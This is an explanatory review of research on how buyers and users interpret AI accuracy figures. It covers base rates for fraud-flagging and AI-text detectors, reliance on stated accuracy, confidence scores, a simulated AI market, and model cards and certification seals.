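Whether people guess too high or too low also depends on the base rate. Most wrong answers in the business problems were too low, but people usually guess far too high in medical problems, where the disease is rare and the test catches most cases. The invoice tool resembles the medical problems, so an officer is more likely to trust its flags too much than too little.

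### Why most people still get it wrong

Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies help (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*). On one account, people have always learned about the world by counting cases, so counts suit the way the mind works. On the other, counts help because they make clear which groups are part of others, such as the 90 caught frauds among the 585 flags. If so, a good diagram should help even when the numbers are percentages. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* gives some support to the second account. Participants got 6% of answers right from percentages in text, and 22% when a branching diagram showed the same percentages. With counts, they got 42% right from text and 60% with the diagram. Because counts also helped with or without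 the diagram, neither account can be ruled out.

Many people given counts do not use them. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 German students, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write down their working. In 49% of the problems that gave counts, students converted them to percentages. They got 9% of those problems right, compared with 61% when they kept the counts. Weber and colleagues attribute this to schooling, which drills students in probabilities and leaves them feeling that counts are not proper mathematics.

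The students chose their own method, so those who kept the counts might have been better at the problems anyway. Weber and colleagues have some evidence against this. Students on the most mathematical teaching course got more answers right than the others (50% against 21%), but they didn't work with counts any more often.

Some people pick the wrong number from those they are given. In the invoice example, the most tempting one is the 90% true positive rate. This is the share of fraudulent invoices that the tool flags, but the officer needs the share of flagged invoices that are fraudulent.

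Having heard of Bayes' rule doesn't seem to help much. Of 91 business students that Hoffrage and colleagues asked at their own institutions, 69% had heard of the rule but only 12% could write it down, and those who knew of it did no better on the problems. In an earlier training study that they cite, people taught to turn percentages into counts gave twice as many accurate answers as people taught to put percentages into the formula. The benefit of counts also depends on numeracy, so some buyers will need more help than others.

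### When a second alarm follows the first

Offices often run a second check on flagged cases. If a second fraud tool had the same rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 frauds and about 25 of the 495 honest invoices. About 76% of the invoices with two flags would be fraudulent. (Two tools that look for the same warning signs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.)

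Natural frequencies make this second step awkward because the user has to turn some of the counts back into rates. The alternative is to use the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the invoice tool, it is 18. The user starts with the odds of fraud, 100 to 9,900, and multiplies the first number by 18 for each independent flag. One flag gives odds of 1,800 to 9,900, or 90 to 495.

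*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant tries both formats in random order. The participants, 167 medical and 162 psychology students in Germany, estimated how likely a person with a positive virus test was to be infected. In the natural frequency format, 10 of 1,000 people were infected. Of these, 8 tested positive, as did 95 of the 990 uninfected people. The right answer is 8 out of 103, because 103 people tested positive in total.

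| | Natural frequencies | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Right after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with natural frequencies on the one-test problem and with likelihood ratios on the two-test problem, but about nine in ten failed the two-test problem even with likelihood ratios. The advantage of natural frequencies for one test came mainly from the medical students. Among the psychology students, who are probably more like ordinary buyers, the two formats did not differ significantly. The answer blanks read "__ out of __", so prompting people to answer in counts evidently isn't enough.

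Students found likelihood ratios harder to understand than natural frequencies, but thought the test was more accurate when it was described with likelihood ratios. On a scale from −50 to 50, their median rating of its accuracy was 8 with likelihood ratios and −12 with natural frequencies, although it was the same test. In the likelihood ratio version, students read that a positive result made infection eight times as likely, and relative figures like this tend to impress people. A seller could truthfully say that a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, even if 85% of the tool's flags are wrong.

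### Reading a table of a model's errors

Computer scientists call the four-way table of invoices a confusion matrix. An officer can work out the share of correct flags from its "flagged" row, but the standard labels are "true positive", "false positive", "true negative" and "false negative". In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) surveyed 102 people online about a standard matrix and found that 98% had trouble with its terms. One person they interviewed asked whether "positive" meant that the system had rated a defendant as high risk or that the defendant had reoffended.

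They then tested new versions on 483 people, using results from a real system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Participants answered 11 questions about the results for two groups of defendants. With the standard matrix, they got 6.7 right on average. Replacing the technical labels with ordinary ones, such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended", raised the average to 8.2. A flow chart with the ordinary labels raised it to 8.9, while a tree diagram and a bar chart made no significant difference overall. Participants did better with the flow chart than with the relabelled matrix but did not find it easier to understand, so a buyer's opinion of a format is again a poor guide to how well it works.

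Plain labels helped most with finding a single count in the table. One question asked what share of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. The town needs the equivalent figure, the share of its flags that are wrong. Shen and colleagues scored this question together with three other comparison questions. On those four, plain labels brought no significant improvement, and the flow chart brought a small one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people could work out the share of wrong flags.

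An earlier online survey seems to show much better understanding, but people answered the questions straight after being taught the material. In December 2016 and January 2017, researchers gave 534 people short lessons on sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals, using weather forecasts and icon arrays. People then got 96% of the questions on sensitivity right and 93% of those on specificity. There was no test beforehand to show what they already knew, and most were unusually good with numbers.

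The bigger difference between the survey and the Bayesian problems is the task. People in the survey had to say what one figure meant or pick the model with the higher one. To work out how likely a flag was to be right, they would have had to combine that figure with the false positive rate and the base rate. Someone can understand that a tool catches 90 of every 100 frauds and still believe that 90 of every 100 flags are right. That person would seem well informed if tested only on what the first figure means. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking the same buyers what a tool's detection rate means and how likely its flags are to be right.

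### What people do with a flag

A flag from software that detects AI-written text may give little information on its own. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" would probably take it as the chance that a student cheated. Schnell points out that the number could instead be the share of sentences that look machine-written, a similarity score, or a figure calibrated on a different group of writers.

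Even when it is clear what an alarm means, its false positive rate may be uncertain. *Reimagining pharmacology education* recounts that Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software to universities, launched its AI detector with a claimed detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100. Turnitin later conceded that the false positive rate could be up to four times higher in some cases. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, about 1 in 12 flagged essays would be human-written under the original figures, and more than 1 in 4 if the false positive rate were four times higher.

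Tests show that false positive rates vary widely with the detector and its settings. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One wrongly flagged 25% of them and another flagged all of them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and also counted its "mixed" label as AI use. A university could make the same change in its settings without telling the staff who read the flags.

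Experiments on how people respond to such flags have mostly measured how much people rely on them. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese-language student paper. An invented detection report gave the paper's AI content as either 7% or 87%, and some versions highlighted four stock sentences in red. Without highlighting, the average mark out of 100 was 73.3 with the 7% report and 60.6 with the 87% report. With highlighting, the averages were 71.9 and 51.6.

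Some teachers may have meant to penalise a student for using AI, but that would not explain why they also rated the paper's logical structure lower, since the argument was identical and a detector does not assess arguments. Du and colleagues also asked the teachers how likely it was that AI had written the paper or helped with it. Without highlighting, the average rating was 2.2 with the 7% report and 5.9 with the 87% report. With highlighting, it was 2.9 and 6.4. The teachers evidently believed the flag, but the experiment doesn't show how far they misjudged its reliability, because the reports were invented and had no true error rate. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detector, and teachers who regularly see false alarms might react less strongly.

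Regular use can also teach people the wrong base rate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people in the UK diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI tool's suggestion. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. One version of the tool was trained on data with far too many dengue cases, so it suggested dengue too often. Its advice doubled people's odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from a version trained on balanced data. Over the session, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice.

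When people's own first answer was wrong and the biased tool's advice was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced version. They seem to have accepted the impression it gave of how common dengue was while distrusting its individual suggestions. However, the sample was small, and the balanced set of cases was split evenly among the three diseases. Dengue was therefore far more common in the experiment than in the instructions, so choosing it often was not always a mistake. Von Felten and colleagues also asked participants to estimate, as a percentage, how likely the tool's diagnoses were to be right. This is the closest measure to the town's question, but the paper does not report the answers.

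*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) proposes that detection reports do the Bayesian calculation for the reader. Instead of "AI detected", a report would give an estimated probability that the writer broke the rules, state the assumed base rate, and warn where the estimate is weak, for example on short texts. This would spare readers a step that most people get wrong. However, the estimate would be only as good as the assumed base rate, and a seller has little way of knowing how much fraud or cheating a particular customer faces.

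The town can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring for itself how often the tool's flags are right. If staff investigate 100 randomly chosen flagged invoices and find 15 frauds, they can estimate without Bayes' rule that roughly 9 to 23% of the tool's flags in their town are right. To learn how many frauds the tool misses, they would also have to check a sample of unflagged invoices, which takes much longer because only about 1 in 940 of those would be fraudulent.

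## Do people use an AI system in proportion to its stated accuracy?

Researchers have tested how stated accuracy affects people's use of an AI system by changing the accuracy figure that people see and watching what they do. People follow a system more when the figure is higher, but they usually adjust too little, so they tend to use good systems too little and bad ones too much.

### What the best response would be

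Using a system in proportion to its accuracy would be a mistake. Suppose a town's housing staff sort applications into urgent and non-urgent and get 80 in 100 right, while an AI tool gets 90 right. If the staff can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong, and its mistakes do no more harm than theirs, they will make the fewest errors by accepting all of its answers. If they accept a random 90% and decide the rest themselves, they will get only 89 in 100 right. If the tool gets only 70 right, they should ignore it, because on accuracy alone the best level of use goes from none to all once the tool becomes more accurate than the staff.

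Partial use makes sense when staff can tell the doubtful answers from the safe ones. They could then accept the safe answers and check the others, and might do better than either they or the tool would alone. Many AI products show a confidence score beside each answer for this purpose.

The staff therefore need to know their own accuracy as well as the tool's, and no brochure can supply that.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

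Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran an early set of experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, to test whether a system's stated accuracy still matters to people after they have seen it work. For each of 40 real speed dates, 1,994 online participants read about the two daters, guessed whether one of them wanted to meet the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their guess. Some were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw the same predictions, so only the stated figure could explain a difference between the groups.

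When people disagreed with the model, those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The exact figure made little difference within each of these two groups, so people seem to have treated accuracy more as "high" or "not high" than as a quantity. Even those who had read the highest figures switched in no more than about 60% of disagreements. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

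Halfway through the experiment, every participant saw their own score and the model's, which was 16 out of 20. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before this feedback and 1.4% after it. It is reasonable for the stated accuracy to matter less after feedback, but 20 cases are too few to make it irrelevant. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring 16 or lower on 20 cases.

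A second experiment, with 757 people, varied how many of the first 20 cases the model got right. When it got all 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it got only 11 right, the stated figure made no detectable difference. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the figure still made a difference after the model got 11 right. Poor results weaken the effect of a seller's claim without always cancelling it. A model that was really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries, so people who still gave weight to the 90% figure trusted it more than the results justified.

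Yin and colleagues also found that, after the feedback, individuals tended to follow the model more if it had scored higher than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. To respond in the best way, people need to compare the model's score with their own, and they could do so here only because the researchers had scored both.

A stated error rate can also change how people read answers they cannot check. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2024), Zhou, Chen and colleagues asked 400 people to sort images of faces into real and AI-generated, with the help of an invented detector. The detector's description gave its false positive rate (the share of real photographs it labelled as fake) as 3% in one round and 30% in another. In both rounds, it was right about only half the images.

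People who learned that a detector mislabels real photographs as fake were more likely to believe it when it labelled a photograph as real. This makes sense only if they assumed that a detector with many false alarms misses few fakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of fakes, and half the photographs are fake, a "real" verdict is right about 91% of the time from the detector with few false alarms and about 88% of the time from the one with many. If a seller publishes only one of the two error rates, buyers have to guess the other.

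### Why 90% may count for less than 90%

Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles, offers one reason why people respond too weakly to accuracy figures. According to the theory, people don't give probabilities their full value when they make decisions. They give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p:

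w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) sets how far the weights bend away from the true probabilities. If γ is 1, there is no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 0.61 for gambles with prizes, which gives these weights:

| Probability of success | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

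Suppose each correct answer from a chatbot saves the town £10. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time is worth £9 a question, but a buyer who follows this curve would pay only about £7.10. They would pay £1.90 for a system that is right 10% of the time and is worth £1. The buyer would also misjudge improvements, adding only 5 points of weight for a 10-point rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% but 9 points for a 1-point rise from 99% to 100%. A seller who can advertise 100% accuracy therefore gains far more than the last point is worth.

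Kamada and colleagues found the same general pattern with AI. Their participants, in groups of 91 and 20, undervalued high accuracy and overvalued low accuracy. Because these groups were small and the 1992 figures come from gambles, the table shows the shape of the effect but can't reliably predict what an officer would pay.

The lower end of the curve probably matters less than the upper end for buyers of AI. With γ at 0.61, people give too much weight only to probabilities below about 34%. Few sellers would offer a system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly less than half the time, since tossing a coin would do better. The error could still affect purchases of systems for harder jobs, such as an agent that completes one software task in ten.

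The weights also differ from beliefs. A buyer may understand that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and still act as if the chance were 71%. A comprehension test would not detect this, and stating the figure more clearly might not fix it.

### Confidence scores for single answers

An accuracy figure covers all of a system's answers, whereas a confidence score applies to a single answer. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match results, meaning that about nine in ten answers scored at 90% are right. The raw scores of neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI, are often too high. Developers can correct them by comparing past scores with past results.

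Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether correcting an AI system's confidence score helps lay people and whether the score's format matters. Participants looked at photographs of 15 skin marks, 3 of them cancers, and judged each one before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The system was right about 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score. The other three saw the raw score as a probability, the corrected score as a probability, or the corrected score as a frequency.

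Correcting the score made no significant difference while it was shown as a probability. Showing it as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the suggestion and reduced their tendency to favour their first judgement. This seems to conflict with the medical evidence, in which percentages and frequencies make events seem about equally likely. A frequency has to count something, so it may have reminded people that the score described similar cases and not just the mark in front of them. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which frequencies brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

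People in the skin cancer experiment also preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so how readily they accepted the system's suggestion depended on whether they had first judged the mark harmless. This is reasonable when one mistake does more harm than the other. A researcher who only counts how often people follow a system can therefore mistake sensible caution for poor judgment.

Confidence scores may matter less when people also have an accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected reliance more than the confidence it displayed. Cao and colleagues describe another experiment in which people relied on an AI system more when shown any accuracy figure, even 50% on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. But Yin and colleagues found no clear difference between people who saw a 60% figure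 and those who saw none, so it is uncertain how much a poor figure helps a seller.

Chatbots usually express doubt in words instead of numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of the people answers from an invented AI search engine. Four of its eight answers were wrong. For some people, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These phrases lowered agreement with the AI's answers from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of questions people got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who searched the internet without AI answers got 74.2% right.

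The improvement depended on how often the search engine was wrong. The first-person phrase lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points when the AI answer was right (89.2% against 92.2%) and raised it by about 8 points when the answer was wrong (52.0% against 43.6%). If these estimates held elsewhere, adding the phrase at random would lower people's overall accuracy whenever the system was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A good system should express doubt mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong, which requires a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

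The phrase also made people less keen to use the search engine again. Their average rating was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 among people who never saw expressions of doubt. A seller who adds the phrase could therefore lose customers, even though it helps them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging how often the answers were right and which ones to doubt. An officer watching a sales demonstration could easily mistake a chatbot's long answers for accurate ones.

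### A simulated market of AI systems

Most of these experiments gave people one AI system, but a buyer usually has to choose among several. Erlei and colleagues came closest to simulating a purchase, with a market in which people could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The 330 participants each made ten decisions on whether a skin mark was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. After each decision they learned whether it was right, and ten new systems replaced the old ones. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, and a wrong one earned nothing.

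Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each system had a test accuracy score and a rating for the quality of its training data. Good systems scored about 90% and had high-quality data. Bad systems all had poor data. Two-thirds of them scored about 65%, but the other third scored about 90%, so a high score didn't guarantee a good system. The design imitates a product whose benchmark score doesn't carry over to real use.

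The market contained three, six or nine bad systems out of ten. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw the accuracy scores. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 participants, all in the market with nine bad systems, saw both accuracy and data quality.

Erlei and colleagues compared these choices with those of a rational player who wants as many coins as possible. Based on earlier studies of the same tasks, they assumed that an unaided person would be right 55% of the time and so earn an average of 16.5 coins per decision. Handing over a decision is free, but the player gives up that expected 16.5 coins.

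In the market with six bad systems, four of the ten systems have accuracy scores of 65% and six have scores of 90%. The four with low scores are all bad, so two of the six with high scores must be bad too. A participant who sees the scores and picks one of those six at random has a 65% chance of a correct decision (4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15%). That earns 19.5 coins on average, three more than deciding alone. Without the scores, a random pick from all ten would be right 45% of the time and earn 13.5 coins on average, so the participant should never hand over a decision.

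The same calculation gives the average earnings per delegated decision in each market:

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 coins | 24.2 coins | 27 coins |
| 6 | 13.5 coins | 19.5 coins | 27 coins |
| 9 | 6.8 coins | 10.1 coins | 27 coins |

A rational player should delegate every decision where the figure is above 16.5 and none where it is below. (The payoffs that Erlei and colleagues publish differ slightly for three and nine bad systems, but they lead to the same choices.)

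Across the groups that saw names only or accuracy scores, people handed about 60% of decisions to an AI system when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The best shares were 100% with three bad systems and zero with nine, so people adjusted in the right direction but much too little. They also learned little about the market from the feedback they got after every round. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

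The accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, even in the market with six bad systems, where people should have gone from never delegating without scores to always delegating with them. The scores did change which systems people chose. People who saw only names picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict, while those who saw accuracy scores avoided many of them. In each set of ten decisions, people with scores earned 36 more coins when there were three bad systems and 24 more when there were six, equivalent to about one more correct decision. With nine bad systems, they earned 8 more coins, which could have been due to chance.

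A partial figure can help buyers considerably if it reliably exposes some of the bad products and enough good ones are on sale. People who saw accuracy scores when six systems were bad earned about as much as people who saw only names when three were bad. In the worst market, three of the four high-scoring systems were bad, so choosing one of them still meant an expected loss. The scores in this experiment were also honest, and participants knew how often a bad system could score well, whereas a town reading sellers' brochures doesn't know whether the scores are honest or how often bad systems get high ones.

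In the worst market, participants who saw data quality as well as accuracy earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw only accuracy, equivalent to about three more correct decisions. As noted earlier, they delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify the one good system with certainty. On average, they earned 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they could have expected from delegating everything. If they nearly always picked the good system, this loss implies that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they made themselves.

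### Why people kept decisions that a better system could make

Risk aversion, which Erlei and colleagues suggest as one cause, is an unlikely explanation in this experiment. Every decision paid either 30 coins or nothing, so delegating to a good system gave a better chance of the same prize. Even a very cautious person should prefer a 90% chance of 30 coins to a 55% chance. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks also did not significantly predict how often they delegated.

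Prospect theory's distorted probability weights do not explain the result, for a similar reason. On the 1992 curve, a 90% chance gets a weight of 71% and a 55% chance gets a weight of 45%, so the AI system is still the better choice. Undervaluing high accuracy could discourage a buyer from paying a fee, but it should not lead someone to refuse a better alternative that is free. Risk aversion may also matter more in a real purchase, where a town could lose far more from a few serious errors than it gains from many correct answers.

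Overconfidence is a better explanation. A participant who expected to be right more than 90% of the time would have been sensible to decide alone. Participants might also have kept only the decisions that felt easy, although they evidently did no better than chance on those. Loan experiments by He and Buijsman suggest something similar. Analogies made the system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability. If so, a clearer accuracy figure will not be enough, because people would still overestimate themselves.

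People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can also come to differ from the figure they have read. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that these beliefs were the strongest predictor of whether people delegated to an AI system. They suggest that early disappointments may make people avoid a system even on tasks it does well. Beliefs also carried over unevenly between tasks. Residents who get good answers about rubbish collection from a council chatbot might therefore trust it too much on housing, where it may be much weaker.

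Seeing a system make mistakes may have a particularly strong effect on trust. Yin and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after watching it make an error, even though it did better than people overall. A system that is right 90% of the time is wrong in about one decision in ten, so most participants in the simulated market who regularly used a good system would have seen at least one mistake.

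Some participants may have wanted to decide for themselves. The 147 coins they gave up were worth about 50 cents, a small price for making a 25-minute task more interesting. Larger payments would test this explanation, though the 10-cent bonuses that Yin and colleagues tried had no detectable effect. Erlei and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have remained distrustful, perhaps worrying about hidden risks that the ratings did not cover. Such caution would be reasonable in a town office, where a real product can fail in ways that two ratings do not capture.

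The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy or explain why they kept a decision. Its result for full information also rests on 30 people in one market. The bad systems were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is much worse than guessing, so avoiding them mattered more than it usually would in a real market.

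A town can deal with at least one of the likely causes before it buys a chatbot. It could give the same 200 questions from residents to the chatbot and to its phone staff, and have someone else mark the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. The officers could then compare the scores to see whether the chatbot was better than their staff, instead of relying on their impression of how good the staff are.

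## What do summary cards, seals and grades do to a buyer's judgment?

A town that can't test a chatbot itself will usually rely on something shorter than the seller's documents. This may be a summary card, which condenses the test results and known risks onto a page, or a seal or grade, which is a trust cue because it gives the town's officers somebody else's verdict. Officers can question the evidence on a card or compare it with another seller's card, but they can only believe or disbelieve a seal. Experiments suggest that cards help people find and use information, and that seals and grades often make a product seem more trustworthy. Most of the AI experiments used invented products with no true quality to compare against, so they can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

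### A drug's effects in one small table

The best evidence for summaries comes from the drug facts box, a table that shows patients what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials of the box in the US. Everyone received real advertisements for two drugs, one group with the usual page of small print and the other with a drug facts box in its place.

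In the first trial, one of two heartburn drugs was much more effective than the other. 70% of the box group recognised this, compared with 8% of the small-print group. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group and 31% of the small-print group chose the better one. The second trial included a statin, a drug that lowers the risk of heart disease. 72% of the box group correctly stated the absolute reduction in risk, compared with 9% of the small-print group. Most of the small-print group overestimated the benefit, and 65% of the group overestimated it at least tenfold.

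These results can show better calibration because clinical trials had already measured the drugs' effects, so the researchers could mark answers right or wrong. The box also printed the rates with and without the drug, which a reader needs for a comparison, whereas an advertisement can just say that a drug works.

An equivalent for the town would put the chatbot beside the service that residents use now. With invented figures, it might look like this:

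| Out of the same 1,000 questions from residents | Phone staff | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing an error | 40 | 20 |
| Errors that could cost a resident money or a home | 2 | 5 |
| Questions left unanswered | 30 | 120 |

An officer can see from the table that this chatbot makes half as many errors as the staff, but that more of its errors are serious and it leaves four times as many questions unanswered. No one seems to have tested a table like this on people buying AI. The medical trials may also overstate the format's benefit, since dense small print is easy to improve on. A regulator had reviewed the evidence on the drugs, whereas a chatbot's seller would probably fill in its own table.

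### One page or a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with AI, in *Impact Assessment Card*. They designed a one-page card with help from 12 people in three focus groups. The card describes a system's purpose, benefits and risks, how the operator addresses those risks, what data the system collects, how accurate its models are and how to complain. A scannable code links to the full report.

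The researchers then recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 lay people who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read about two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They read the card for one system and a full report, with much the same content, for the other. After each, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Lay people wrote to the business using it, and the others wrote to an ethics committee. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

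| | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Lay people | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Lay people, developers and compliance experts all wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. Lay people with the card outscored the developers and compliance experts who had the report. Among lay people, 70% preferred the card to the report, compared with 58% in each of the other groups.

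This is a real benefit to a council officer who has to write a recommendation to a deadline, but it doesn't show that the card improved anyone's estimate of how well the systems worked. To score 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and support it with varied arguments about matters such as risks, data and benefits. An email in favour could score as well as one against. Someone could therefore be badly wrong in believing that the checkout almost never mistakes one customer for another, and still get a high mark for a well-argued email recommending it. The systems were invented, so there was no true failure rate to compare with that belief.

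The card may also have made the task easier for reasons that have little to do with understanding. It lists risks in short phrases beside the measures against them, and participants could retype these phrases into their emails, though they couldn't paste them. Scorers might also have recognized wording taken from the card.

A small change to the experiment would test calibration. Before writing, participants could estimate how many of 1,000 number plates the car park system would misread. Some could get a card for a system that works well and others a card for one that works badly. If the card is effective, the estimates should follow the real error rates, and more people should reject the bad system.

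A few participants suspected that the card left things out. One developer found it "a little simple" and worried that something was missing from the big picture, and a lay participant complained that a filled-in box meant little without an explanation. Bogucka and colleagues say that cards should not replace full reports, particularly when someone has to prove compliance.

### Longer documents can look more trustworthy

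Bogucka and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed non-experts a short and a longer version of a model card. People found the longer version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

Both results are ratings, and people's ratings of a format have been a poor guide to what they learn from it. Still, the second result suggests that length itself may increase trust, as it seemed to with chatbot answers. Readers may take a long document as a sign that the developer has been thorough. The longer card may also have contained reassuring details that the short one lacked, in which case some of the extra trust was reasonable.

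A seller who wants to look trustworthy has a reason to publish more than buyers will read. An officer who trusts a system less after reading a short card hasn't necessarily been misled, because if the officer had expected too much, the lower trust is more accurate.

Schlicker and colleagues point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) that people who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may watch it less carefully, and those who underestimate it may ignore correct answers.

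### A seal for AI

Certification seals, like those on organic food and hotels, show that a product has passed an outside body's check against a list of criteria. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested a real seal, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A separate committee reviews their report before awarding the label for three years.

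The researchers surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants or making a medical diagnosis. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and rated the same systems again after learning that each had received it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. Average trust in the high-stakes uses with the label was still lower than trust in the low-stakes uses without it.

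The design probably exaggerates the increase. Between the two ratings, the survey asked people for their impression of the label and whether it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing the label, so it isn't clear how much the ratings would have risen anyway.

A larger problem for a buyer is what the label covers. Its "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. An officer who sees "reliability" on a chatbot's certificate could easily take it to mean that few answers are wrong. In interviews with 12 other people, eleven found that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind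 trust", and one wanted a criterion that would distinguish an AI that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. In the survey, just 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

How far buyers should trust a seal depends on what the auditors check. Suppose that 50 of 100 chatbots give good answers and 50 give bad ones. If auditors test the answers, they might pass 45 of the good chatbots and 15 of the bad ones. Then 45 of the 60 chatbots with the seal would be good, compared with 5 of the 40 without it, and buyers would be right to trust the seal. If auditors check only data protection, they might pass 30 good chatbots and 30 bad ones, and a chatbot with the seal would be no more likely to give correct answers than one without it. Scharowski and colleagues' survey would have had the same results in both markets, because participants rated descriptions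 of systems and never saw one give an answer.

### Who issued it, and what happens after the purchase

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, except that trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. It is sensible to consider the issuer, since a seal is only as reliable as the institution behind it. But people may still trust the wrong seals, because a well-known institution might run a superficial audit and an obscure laboratory a thorough one.

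Participants also had trouble saying what they wanted from a seal and recognising it when they saw it. They most wanted verification of the system, but they understood verification seals the least. Officers in the same position might ask a seller for a verified product and be unable to tell whether they had got one.

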